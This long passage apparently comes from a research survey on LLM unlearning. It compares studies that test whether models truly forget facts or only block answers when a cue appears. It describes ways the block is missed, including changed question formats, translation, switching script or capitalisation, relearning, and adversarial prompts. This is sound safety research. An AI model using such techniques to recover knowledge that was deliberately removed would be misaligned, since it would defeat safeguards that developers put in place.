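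The large drop after a WMDP question still needs a control. Ling and colleagues compared it with the original model's drop on the same prompts, but an unlearned model might handle any two-question prompt badly, as Jeung and colleagues found for refusal training. Putting a harmless question first would measure how much of the drop comes from the two-question format. Another useful test would ask about biology close to the forgotten topic without using words likely to trigger the block. A model that only blocks output should answer these questions correctly, while one that has lost the knowledge would still make errors.

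For RMU, researchers could also delete the added direction from the residual stream and repeat the harmless questions with the cue in place. Any question that the model had failed before but now answered correctly would count as one that had set off the block.

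## Forgotten-topic questions that the block misses

A block that depends on a cue should miss questions about the forgotten topic that lack the cue. In the hotel, the receptionist who listens for the famous guest's name still gives the room number to the florist, who doesn't say it. In a gated model, $g(x)$ stays near 0 on such a question and the model gives its original answer. A model that had lost the fact would fail however the question was asked. Researchers can therefore look for misses by asking for the same fact in a different format, wording, language or script.

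A correct answer to the changed question shows that the fact survived, but it doesn't prove that a gate failed to detect its cue. A model may store several routes to the same fact, and unlearning may have weakened only one of them. Unlearning may also have made one wording of the answer less probable and another more probable.

### Changing the format of the question

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested four unlearning methods on facts about 200 famous people. It tested each fact in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question that the model had to answer one character at a time. The last two formats make the model produce tokens that were not in the unlearning data, such as the letter of an option. The table shows the percentage drop in the probability of the correct answer for an eight-billion-parameter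 Llama 3 model, with the drop on retained facts in brackets.

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 (8) | 49 (21) | 20 (8) | 15 (4) |
| NPO | 47 (6) | 53 (21) | 20 (7) | 17 (5) |
| Refusal training | 58 (48) | 34 (29) | 6 (5) | 19 (14) |
| DPO | 49 (33) | 27 (20) | 4 (1) | 12 (6) |

Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on plain text about the people, worked about equally well on direct and fill-in questions. Refusal training and DPO, which trained on questions with answers, worked best on direct questions and had almost no effect on multiple choice. Refusal training also hurt answers to direct questions about retained facts nearly as much as answers about forgotten ones, so the question format seems to have triggered refusals more than the person did.

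The multiple-choice column makes the misses look larger than they are. If each question had four options, a model with no knowledge would give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. NPO lowered that probability from 71.5% to 57.5%, which is 30% of the way to guessing. On the fill-in questions, which ask for the same facts, the drop was 53%. The contrast is clearer for refusal training, which went only 9% of the way to guessing. On a Mistral model, NPO seemed to suppress even spelled-out answers, which fell by 80%, but the answers it was meant to retain fell by 72% in that format.

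Ye and colleagues describe all four methods as having no retain loss, so forgetting can depend on the format even when nothing trains the model to keep other answers.

Their own method builds a gate that responds to a person's name. It edits one weight matrix so that the activity pattern for one name, such as Stephen King, leads to the internal vector for another, such as Donald Trump. The model then answers questions about King with facts about Trump. On Llama, the edit lowered the probability of correct answers by 71% on direct questions, 29% on spelled-out ones and about a quarter on multiple choice. These drops exceed those of the four trained methods, and the probability of retained answers fell by at most 8%. Using a cue that all four formats share therefore reduced the misses, even though the edit targets recognition of the name rather than the facts.

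### Probability that moves to another answer

Unlearning lowers the probability of "1947", Stephen King's year of birth, but not of the letter that stands for 1947 in a list of options. The weak effect on multiple-choice questions may therefore have little to do with whether the model recognises the topic.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar leak in response to the original question. One invented author in TOFU typically writes her books in English. When asked about this after unlearning with NPO, a small Llama model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The original answer now had a probability of only 0.06 and shared few words with the reply, so the model appeared to have forgotten the fact when judged by the usual scores.

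They call this the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering one of them raises others, and gradient ascent raises them unevenly. Let $z_v$ be the score from which the model computes the probability $\pi_v$ of token $v$, and let $y$ be the token to forget. A small step of size $\eta$ on the scores gives

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=\eta\,\pi_v\quad (v\ne y)$$

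Suppose the forgotten token has a probability of 0.90, a synonym 0.08 and an unrelated word 0.02. Removing the forgotten token and rescaling the other two would give the synonym 0.80 and the unrelated word 0.20. But the synonym's score at first rises four times as fast as the unrelated word's, so the synonym ends up above 0.80. In a real model, the scores depend on shared weights, so the shift is less exact.

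To test the idea, Li, Wang and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A language model rated the most probable fifth as closest in meaning to the correct answers. As training lowered the probability of the exact answer, the probability of this group at first rose under both gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent later made these answers improbable too, but they stayed probable under NPO. After NPO training, the model's replies were much closer in meaning to the original answers than a retrained model's were. When the researchers added the model's own confident answers to the forget set, the probabilities of the exact answer and its close alternatives fell together.

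Squeezing explains how a model can still state a forgotten fact in other words when asked the same question, but not why it states the fact when the question changes and the answer stays the same.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares forget losses that act on the output with losses that act on intermediate activations. Lowering the output score of a harmful answer stopped a Llama model from recalling it, but the model still recognised the answer in multiple-choice questions. The losses on intermediate activations removed both abilities. This suggests that the block misses some multiple-choice questions because of where the forget loss acts, rather than because a topic cue is missing.

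### Other languages and scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested forgetting across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught three multilingual models a set of facts, based largely on TOFU, in one of 27 languages. They then unlearned the facts in that language and stopped each run at about the same level of forgetting. For each language, they calculated

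$$\text{removal}=1-\frac{p_{\text{unl}}-p_{\text{ret}}}{p_{\text{orig}}-p_{\text{ret}}}$$

where $p$ is the average probability of the correct answer in the unlearned, retrained or original model. A value of 0% means that unlearning changed nothing, and 100% means that the model matches one that never learned the facts.

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in the training language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
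| Removal with the question translated | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer translated | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

Translating only the question recovered little of the forgotten knowledge. Translating the answer as well recovered more after SimNPO and RMU, as expected if unlearning had mainly suppressed particular answer tokens. That explanation fits SimNPO better than RMU, whose forget loss acts on activations rather than on the answer's probability. After gradient difference, removal exceeded 100%, meaning that correct answers were less probable than in a model that had never learned them. This suggests suppression or general damage.

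In a smaller test in Hindi, Skow and colleagues varied the script of the questions but kept the answers in the native script. They made a model unlearn facts using questions in either the native script or Latin letters, then asked it questions in both. In one example, they used questions in Latin letters to make the model forget which genre an invented author writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in the native script.

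The pattern held across 16 training runs. The loss on the answer was higher when the question was in the same script as the unlearning questions than when it was in the other script, by 6.05 nats with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU. (An increase of six nats divides the answer's probability by about 400.) The block therefore depended on the form of the question. Squeezing cannot account for the difference, because the answer was the same whichever script the question used.

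It is unclear why changing the script mattered so much here when translated questions stayed mostly blocked in the larger test. The Hindi runs all stopped after 100 updates rather than at a set level of forgetting, which may explain part of the difference.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, also found a gap between the two scripts. They made models forget 10% of TOFU's authors in English, then ran the forget-quality test on translations, counting a value above 0.1 as a pass.

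| Language of the test | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| Romanized Hindi | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Native-script Hindi | 0.0396 | 0.0398 |

Of these five tests, both models failed only the one in native-script Hindi. Aya 23 was also tested in Chinese, where it failed in the native script (0.0457) and passed in romanized text (0.153). Llama's value in native-script Hindi was below $10^{-16}$ before unlearning, so the English unlearning had some effect even there.

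The paper's method, UNLEARN, trains a small set of weights on the target facts, removes the part that related tasks share, and subtracts most of the remainder from the model. It does not pair a forget loss with a retain loss. A gap between scripts can therefore appear without the pairing that pushes a model toward blocking output.

Adding more languages to the forget set reduces the misses. Skow and colleagues trained models on the same facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the models' replies still gave the full forgotten answer. Unlearning in all six languages lowered this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish replies from 3% to 17%.

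### Rewordings that stay blocked

In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the block missed almost no reworded questions. They taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, in ten languages, about events after its release, such as Hurricane Helene. Each fact had a standard question for training and three rewordings used only for testing. They then used six methods to make the model unlearn the facts in one language at a time.

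Rewording the standard questions about the forgotten facts changed the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones by only −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points. If the block had missed the reworded questions, the overlap would have been much higher.

For some methods, this shows little because the model could hardly answer anything. Gradient ascent, for example, left an overlap of about 0.02 on both forgotten and retained facts. NPO gives a fairer test because it scored 0.74 on retained facts and 0.08 on forgotten ones in the language used for unlearning, so any misses could show up in the model's answers.

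The result is evidence against a gate that responds only to the exact wording of the training questions. A gate that responds to the hurricane's name could still produce it, because rewordings usually keep the name. Removing the facts would also produce this result.

Wording mattered more for retained facts. In the language used for unlearning, the model scored up to 20.7 points lower on reworded questions about these facts than on the standard questions. The retain loss covered only the standard questions, so the block may have spread to the reworded ones. Some of the gap may also come from rote learning, because the model had first learned each fact from its standard question.

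Forgetting also carried over to other languages. In those languages, NPO reduced overlap on forgotten facts from 0.77 to 0.11, but overlap on retained facts also fell, to 0.39, so some of the apparent forgetting was general damage. How much carried over also depended on the language used for unlearning. After gradient difference in Bengali, the model still scored 0.52 on English questions about the forgotten facts, while after unlearning in English it scored only 0.01 in Bengali.

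### Relearning through a shared sentence form

Researchers can also study the role of sentence form by retraining the model after unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a Llama 2 model unlearned ten TOFU authors, and the researchers then tried to restore the authors' full names with two kinds of data. The first was other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second was questions asking for the full names of retained authors, in nearly the same sentence form as the forgotten questions.

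After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the set that shared the topic brought back no names, but a few updates on the set that shared the form brought some back. NPO and a third method, SCRUB, were also more vulnerable to retraining on the shared form than on the shared topic.

These results conflict with Hu and colleagues' earlier conclusion that retraining restores more when the new data are closer to the forgotten topic. Their datasets differed in size, so the model received more training updates on some than on others. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every dataset the same number of updates and compared the best scores, most of the advantage of closer data disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless placeholder text restored about as much as passages about him.

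If the block responds to sentence form, retraining on one full-name question could disable it for the rest, which would explain the TOFU result. But the block was barely selective, since the model's word overlap on retained questions was only 0.10 after unlearning with the original forget set. Training on retained full-name questions may therefore have repaired general damage to the model's ability to answer that kind of question.

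Sondej and Yang provide evidence for such repair. By comparing weight updates, they estimated that unlearning the capital of France also unlearns the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, because sentences stating the two facts produce similar activity inside the model. Retraining on either fact would then help restore the other without any gate. When they retrained models after 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, retraining reversed only the forgetting that came after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%.

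Names did not recover when the TOFU researchers had GPT-4o reword the forget questions into many sentence forms. No names returned after 50 unlearning steps, and overlap on retained questions rose from 0.10 to 0.41. Training now suppressed the names about as strongly as the stock phrases around them, so the form of the forget data affects what the forget loss suppresses. However, retraining changes the weights, so this result doesn't show which questions the original block would have missed.

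### A missed cue or a surviving route

Some evidence suggests that a model can retrieve the same fact by partly separate routes. Lizzo and Heck found that subtracting weights shared across languages caused forgetting in all of them, while subtracting weights specific to one language mainly affected that language. Unlearning in English could therefore leave part of the route used for Hindi questions intact, without teaching the model to block output.

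A model can also rebuild a forgotten fact from related ones. For instance, a model that has forgotten that two people are siblings could work it out from their parents' names. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this problem by finding and cutting such chains of related facts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), attempts to recover forgotten knowledge were often more successful with multi-step reasoning questions than with single-step ones. This held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two other methods on most of the models. Multi-step questions may avoid the cue, but they may also draw on facts that unlearning never touched. The same ambiguity applies to the reverse and indirect questions in the SUITE benchmark.

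*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same input before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. This fits a block in the later layers better than damage to an early step in retrieving the fact, although high overall similarity can hide a small but important change.

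The three explanations predict different results when researchers change the question and the answer separately:

| Test | Missed cue | Surviving route | Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form of question, same answer | The fact returns if the cue is gone | The fact returns if the question uses an intact route | No reason for the fact to return |
| Same question, new form of answer | The fact stays blocked | The fact may return | The fact may return |
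| Old cue added to a question that the block missed | The block acts again | The fact stays available | No new effect |

The Hindi experiment is an example of the first test, and its result fits either a missed cue or a surviving route. The rephrased answers after NPO are an example of the second test. None of these studies ran the third test, which would distinguish a missed cue from a surviving route. Researchers could take a native-script Hindi question about a forgotten author, one the model still answers, and put a romanized sentence about that author before it. The model should then stop answering if a gate responds to romanized mentions of the author, but should still answer if the native-script route is intact. A romanized sentence about a retained author would serve as the control.

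For RMU, researchers could also measure the length of the added vector on questions that the model still answers correctly. If a question did not trigger the gate, the vector should be short or absent. If the vector has its full length, the fact must have reached the output despite the block.

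## How the retain set decides where the blocking stops

The forget loss and the retain loss constrain a gate only on their own examples. Suppose a model has to forget the 1986 disaster in which the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and no retain example contains the shuttle's name. A gate that reacts to the name then lowers the forget loss without blocking any retain examples. After training, it blocks a question about the shuttle's first flight but fails to block a question that describes the disaster without naming the shuttle. If the retain set included the question about the first flight, the retain loss would penalise a gate that reacted to the name alone, so training would favour a narrower cue.

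As the comparison of losses suggested, close retain data sharpen the gate only while some feature still separates them from the forget set.

### Retain questions at graded distances

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a dataset called SUITE that marks this boundary in the training data. For two of its four topics, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, the model should forget one part of a person's life and keep the rest.

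The Challenger disaster questions cover 25 facts, such as the 73 seconds between liftoff and the break-up. A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the fact, while a reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it concerns. An indirect question asks for the fact without naming the shuttle, for instance by mentioning the disaster of January 1986. Models are trained on the direct and reverse questions, and the indirect ones are used only in the test.

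The retain questions resemble the forget questions in different ways, so each kind makes a different cue costly:

| Retain questions | Example | A cue that becomes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Same entity | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight | The shuttle's name |
| Nearby topics | The shuttle Columbia and its own disaster | Shuttles or shuttle accidents |
| Distant topics | Other accidents and space missions | Accidents or spaceflight in general |
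| Same sentence form | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres | The words "How many seconds after" |
| Same word in another sense | The depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep | The word "Challenger" |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | None in particular |

The topics in the first three rows form 16 tiers, numbered from 0 (the shuttle itself) to 15 (the topics most distant from it). Training uses half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10. The test uses the other half and all the questions in tiers 11 to 15, so it also measures whether the boundary holds on topics missing from the training data.

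In the scores below, a fact counts as recoverable if any wording of any of its questions gets the model to produce it. The retain score is the percentage of retain questions that the model answers correctly. The model in these tests, a Llama with three billion weights, scored only 51.1% before unlearning.

### Training on a plain retain set

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a simpler dataset, modelled on an earlier benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. Its forget set has only direct questions, and its retain set has 125 questions from tiers 1 to 5, so the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget set.

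On the plain dataset's own test, unlearning seemed to work. NPO left 16% of the facts recoverable and scored 76.5% on the retain questions, far above the original model's 27.7%. But those questions were rewordings of the ones in the retain set, and the model had learned their answers through the retain loss. On new questions from the same tiers, NPO scored 20.8% and the original model 36.0%, so the retain loss had protected its own examples but not the topics around them.

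The table shows where training on the plain dataset damaged the model, measured by the percentage of correct answers on SUITE's test. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the disaster.

| Method | Same entity | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Same word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 86.0 |
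| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 20.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 84.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |

Every method scored badly on the shuttle itself, the closest subject that the retain set left out. RMU and JensUn++ kept most of their other scores, so their blocking extended too far but had a fairly sharp boundary. Gradient difference also lost 22 points on general knowledge, so mistaken blocking can explain only part of its losses.

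#### A gate that depends on a capital letter

RMU's cue was extremely narrow. Peleg and colleagues asked the model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which carmaker produces the Challenger, and it answered all ten with gibberish. When they wrote the name with a small "c", the model correctly answered "Dodge" to the carmaker question. Its answers to the other lowercase questions were often wrong but looked like ordinary answers. Language models usually represent the capitalised and lowercase forms of a word with different tokens, and the gate seems to have responded only to the capitalised one.

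A gate of this kind should also miss questions about the disaster that leave out the name, and it did. After RMU, direct questions brought out 4% of the facts. Direct and indirect questions together brought out 80%, compared with 92% in the original model. Indirect questions have the same answers as direct ones, so a lower probability for particular answer words cannot explain the difference. Reverse questions brought out every fact, but they are weaker evidence because their answer is the shuttle's name, which training on the plain forget set never taught the model to withhold.

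The capitalisation test changes only the cue in the question, so it is unusually clear evidence of a gate. One could extend it to the forgotten facts by asking direct questions about the disaster with the name in lowercase. If the capitalised name is the only cue, the model should state those facts again.

Other methods reacted less selectively to the same ten questions. JensUn, the predecessor of JensUn++, is trained to reply "No idea" to forget questions. Six of its answers to the capitalised questions contained "No", as did two of its answers to the lowercase ones. Gradient difference often gave garbled answers to both versions. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but two of its answers mentioned the disaster unprompted.

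### Training on SUITE

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE and tested them in the same way:

| Method | Recoverable facts, plain data | Recoverable facts, SUITE | Retain score, plain data | Retain score, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
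| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Gradient difference improved most on the retain questions, coming within six points of the original model's 51.1%. NPO forgot much more, but its retain score did not improve.

SUITE changes the forget questions as well as the retain questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the retain set. With NPO, for example, reverse questions brought out 92% of the facts from the model trained on the plain data and none from the model trained on SUITE. The main reason is probably that SUITE's forget set includes reverse questions and the plain one does not. On direct and indirect questions together, the drop was smaller, from 28% to 12%.

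The training settings also differed, because Peleg and colleagues tuned them separately for each dataset. On SUITE, gradient difference used a tenth of the learning rate it used on the plain data and twice the relative weight on the retain loss. These settings probably account for some, but not all, of the 21-point gain. In another run on SUITE, with equal weights and a fifth of the plain run's learning rate, gradient difference left no recoverable facts and still scored 39.7 on the retain questions.

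RMU failed even on SUITE. Direct and indirect questions together still brought out 68% of the facts, and reverse questions brought out 96%. In another run, a tenfold higher learning rate lowered the share of recoverable facts only to 76%, while the retain score fell to 18.8 and MMLU accuracy fell to about chance. RMU failed possibly because it changes only a few early layers. Once the retain set also contains the shuttle's name, the gate has to respond to the name and the accident in combination, which early layers may not yet represent.

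#### Which parts of SUITE matter

In some experiments, Peleg and colleagues kept the forget questions fixed and left out one kind of retain question at a time. They tested only JensUn++, which left no recoverable facts in any of these runs. The retain score fell most, from 50.5 to 48.5, without the questions that share a sentence form with the forget questions. It fell to 49.5 without the questions that use the same words in another sense, and to 50.0 without the general-knowledge questions.

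Leaving out the questions that use the same words in another sense even raised the score on such questions, from 62 to 68. Peleg and colleagues point out that the tier 0 questions also contain the word "Challenger", so they may already discourage the model from using it as a cue for blocking. These experiments kept all the topic tiers, including tier 0, whose absence from the plain retain set seems to have done the most damage, so they provide little evidence of how much the closest retain data contribute.

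How the examples are combined in training also matters. SUITE pairs each retain question with a particular forget question. The one about Usain Bolt's time, for example, appears with the Challenger question it imitates. When Peleg and colleagues used the same data without this pairing, the share of recoverable facts rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 12% to 28% for NPO. They suggest that pairing makes the model rely on the content of a question instead of its surface form. This should also reduce false alarms, but the retain scores showed no clear trend.

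#### How JensUn++ sets its targets

On retain questions, JensUn++ compares the model's whole output distribution with the original model's at each token:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. Unlike the KL divergence, it has an upper limit. The first token gets half the total weight $w_t$, because a wrong first token can make the rest of the answer go wrong.

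The forget loss has the same form, with a fixed refusal as the target. In half of the cases the refusal starts immediately, and in the rest it follows part of the true answer. When Peleg and colleagues trained only on immediate refusals, 48% of the facts remained recoverable, although the training loss had fallen below $10^{-6}$. A gate that acts only at the start of an answer can therefore bring the forget loss close to zero and still fail to block the answers to many questions.

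JensUn++ also balances the two losses. Once both exceed a small threshold, it multiplies the forget loss by $\|g_r\|/\|g_f\|$, the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient, both measured at the model's output. Without this scaling, the forget loss would dominate early in training, when the retain gradient is small.

### Refusals that spread to retained questions

After training on the plain data, the JensUn++ model answered none of the tier 0 questions correctly. For example, it refused to say what year the shuttle Challenger first flew. After training on SUITE, it answered 36% of them correctly, not far below the original model's 44%, while output about the disaster itself stayed fully blocked. Tier 0 differs from the forget set mainly in which facts about the shuttle it covers, so this is the clearest sign in SUITE that the retain data determines where the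 blocking stops.

Yuan and colleagues had already described such excess refusals in 2024, in models trained to answer "I don't know". These models refused many retained questions even when training included an ordinary retain loss. Cross-entropy on the retain set has no separate term for refusals, but their remedy, called answer preservation, does. For each retain question, it trains the model to raise the probability of the correct answer relative to that of a refusal.

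*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea in KARU, an unlearning method based on reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, which are scored token by token. On retain questions, KARU rewards tokens that state the fact and penalizes tokens that belong to a refusal. On forget questions, it swaps the rewards and penalties.

One of their comparison models, an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained only on refusals to questions about famous people, shows part of the reason for such a penalty. On related subjects it was meant to retain, its word overlap with the correct answers fell from 87.6 to 77.9, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was still 58.7 on the forgotten people, so the model had begun refusing some retained questions while still answering many of those it was meant to refuse.

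### Which neighbours need protection

Since retain sets are small, it helps to know which kinds of neighbour data protect the most. *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compares three kinds. If the model has to forget J. K. Rowling, the first kind is questions about other writers, such as Mark Twain. The second is questions about people connected with her, such as the actress Emma Watson. The third is questions about unrelated people in the same sentence form, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?" for "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

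To find questions with the same form, Chang and Lee replaced the names in each question with placeholders and compared the results letter by letter:

$$\mathrm{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{distance}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}$$

Here $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the questions with placeholders, and $|s'|$ is the length of a question. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other. The questions about Rowling's and Mandela's births become identical, so their similarity is 1.

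Unlearning did the most damage to questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, especially when they also shared a topic or a connection with the forgotten people. Chang and Lee then used each kind of question as the retain set. Questions with the same form best protected others of that form, and they protected the remaining retained questions at least as well as the other kinds did.

The sentence form may not be the only cause. Questions that begin "When was" and end in "born" all have dates as answers, so suppressing dates would damage retained questions of this form even if the gate did not depend on wording. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that rewording the forget questions while keeping the same answers reduced the damage to retained questions, so form probably contributes. A developer can therefore narrow the block by rewording the forget questions, without adding retain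 examples.

#### Connected facts and similar people

In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) divided neighbour data differently. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 little-known people from Wikipedia, including Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. Direct neighbours are questions about things linked to a forgotten person, such as Florence, while indirect neighbours are questions about people in the same profession, such as the historian Leonardo Bruni.

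With both gradient difference and NPO, the model forgot less when the retain set held only indirect neighbours than when it held only direct ones. One explanation is that questions about Bruni, an indirect neighbour, look much like questions about Varchi, the forgotten topic, so a gate has fewer cues to tell them apart. Questions about Florence, a direct neighbour, don't involve a similar person, so a gate could separate them more easily.

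The indirect retain set was also larger, which meant more training on the forget questions, because the 98 forget questions were repeated until every retain question had a partner. This would normally strengthen forgetting, which makes the opposite result more striking. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that a retain set should combine several kinds of neighbour, because relying on one kind worked less well.

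They also compared ways of matching forget questions with retain questions. Using only one retain question for each forget question gave poor results. Their MELU method, which matches each forgotten person's questions only with those about that person's neighbours, was more stable than cycling through the sets in an arbitrary order. This agrees with the benefit of pairing in SUITE, although SUITE matches questions by form rather than by person.

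### Sampling nearby examples more often

A developer who cannot collect better retain data can still change how often training uses each example. Xu and colleagues measured the distance between each retain example and the forget set, using the model's internal representations. After unlearning, the model's answers had changed most on the closest examples. KARU therefore samples those examples more often, with the weight

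$$w(x)=1+\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}(x)}{\lceil\alpha N\rceil}\right)$$

where $N$ is the size of the retain set and the closest example has rank 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the examples count as close, and $\beta$ sets how much extra weight they get. With $\beta=1$, training draws the closest example almost twice as often as a distant one.

This is a cleaner test of the retain data than the SUITE comparison, because the examples themselves and the forget loss stay the same. Xu and colleagues ran it with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about real people. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers. The last column gives scores on prompts designed to get around the block.

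| Training | Retained questions | Forget questions, average | Forget questions, plain | Forget questions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, uniform sampling | 61.6 | 24.0 | 17.7 | 26.8 |
| PPO, sampling by closeness | 67.7 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 65.3 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, sampling by closeness | 71.1 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

The retain score rose by about six points in both cases, while the average forget score barely moved because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. The models revealed less about the forgotten people in response to plain questions and more in response to adversarial prompts. A gate with a narrower cue would produce this pattern, since it would still catch ordinary questions but miss more of the unusual ones. Reducing false alarms may therefore increase misses, though two pairs of runs are not enough to establish this.

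### The number of retain examples

Ling and colleagues tested whether the amount of retain data matters, using RA², their method of moving forget activations toward those of ordinary text. They trained on 500, 250, 100, 50 or 25 WikiText passages and repeated the smaller sets so that every run saw the same number of examples.

| Distinct retain texts | MMLU | MMLU with an inserted forget word | MMLU after a hazardous question | With the "biosecurity risk" label |
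|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 56.3 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 48.4 |

On ordinary MMLU questions, 25 texts did about as well as 500. Accuracy after a hazardous question was ten points higher with 25 texts than with 500, but accuracy with the "biosecurity risk" label was eight points lower. The label scores are all multiples of 1/64, so that drop is probably a difference of five questions.

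Ling and colleagues do not report accuracy on the hazardous questions for these runs. A model that had forgotten less would also have fewer false alarms, which could explain the ten-point gain. All the passages also came from general Wikipedia text. The test shows that a few varied texts can preserve general performance, but 25 passages about viruses might have quite a different effect.

### Retain data that overlap with the forget set

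The retain data closest to the forget data would come from the same field and use the same words, like the texts that Li and colleagues set aside for WMDP. In a 2024 experiment with Adaptive RMU, the retain texts came from the same fields as the forget texts and shared much of their wording, and the model barely forgot anything.

The RMU loss shows why. Take an activation that occurs equally often in both sets, such as the one for a common word in any biology paper. If a gate of strength $g$ acts on it, the two terms of the loss add up to

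$$\big[\alpha_f(1-g)^2+\alpha_r\,g^2\big]\,\|z_{\text{ref}}-cu\|^2$$

which is smallest at

$$g=\frac{\alpha_f}{\alpha_f+\alpha_r}$$

If the retain loss has 99 times the weight of the forget loss, the best value of $g$ is 0.01, and the activation moves only 1% of the way to the random vector. A smaller retain weight would let it move further, but by the same amount in both sets, so the model's performance would drop as much on ordinary biology as on dangerous biology.

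SUITE's retain questions are close to the forget set but don't have this effect on most methods. A retain question may share the shuttle's name or the sentence form with a forget question, but none asks about the disaster, so the combination of features still separates the two sets. Papers on dangerous and ordinary virology may differ in only a few sentences, but RMU applies its loss to every token. Choosing closer retain data therefore helps only as long as the model can represent the remaining difference and the forget loss acts on the text where that difference appears.

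*Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (2026) divides training into two phases to handle retained examples that are closely related to the forget set. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on less related retained examples. The second repairs the accuracy lost on closely related ones, using projected gradients and a penalty based on the distance between distributions. This order keeps the closely related examples from limiting forgetting in the first phase, but accuracy on them drops before it is repaired.

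### Changing the model and keeping the data

The boundary may also depend on how the original model represents the two topics. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model and keeping the unlearning data and methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, then made each one forget biology.

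The models differed in how much of their training separated biology from everything else. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. During a separation phase, biology articles updated only these reserved weights. A random tenth of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved weights switched off, which trained the rest of the network to work without them. One model had no separation phase, and in the others it covered the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training steps, or all of them.

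A longer phase left the models' final representations of biology further from those of other articles by all three distance measures, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to retained text at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 nats per token in the loss on biology.

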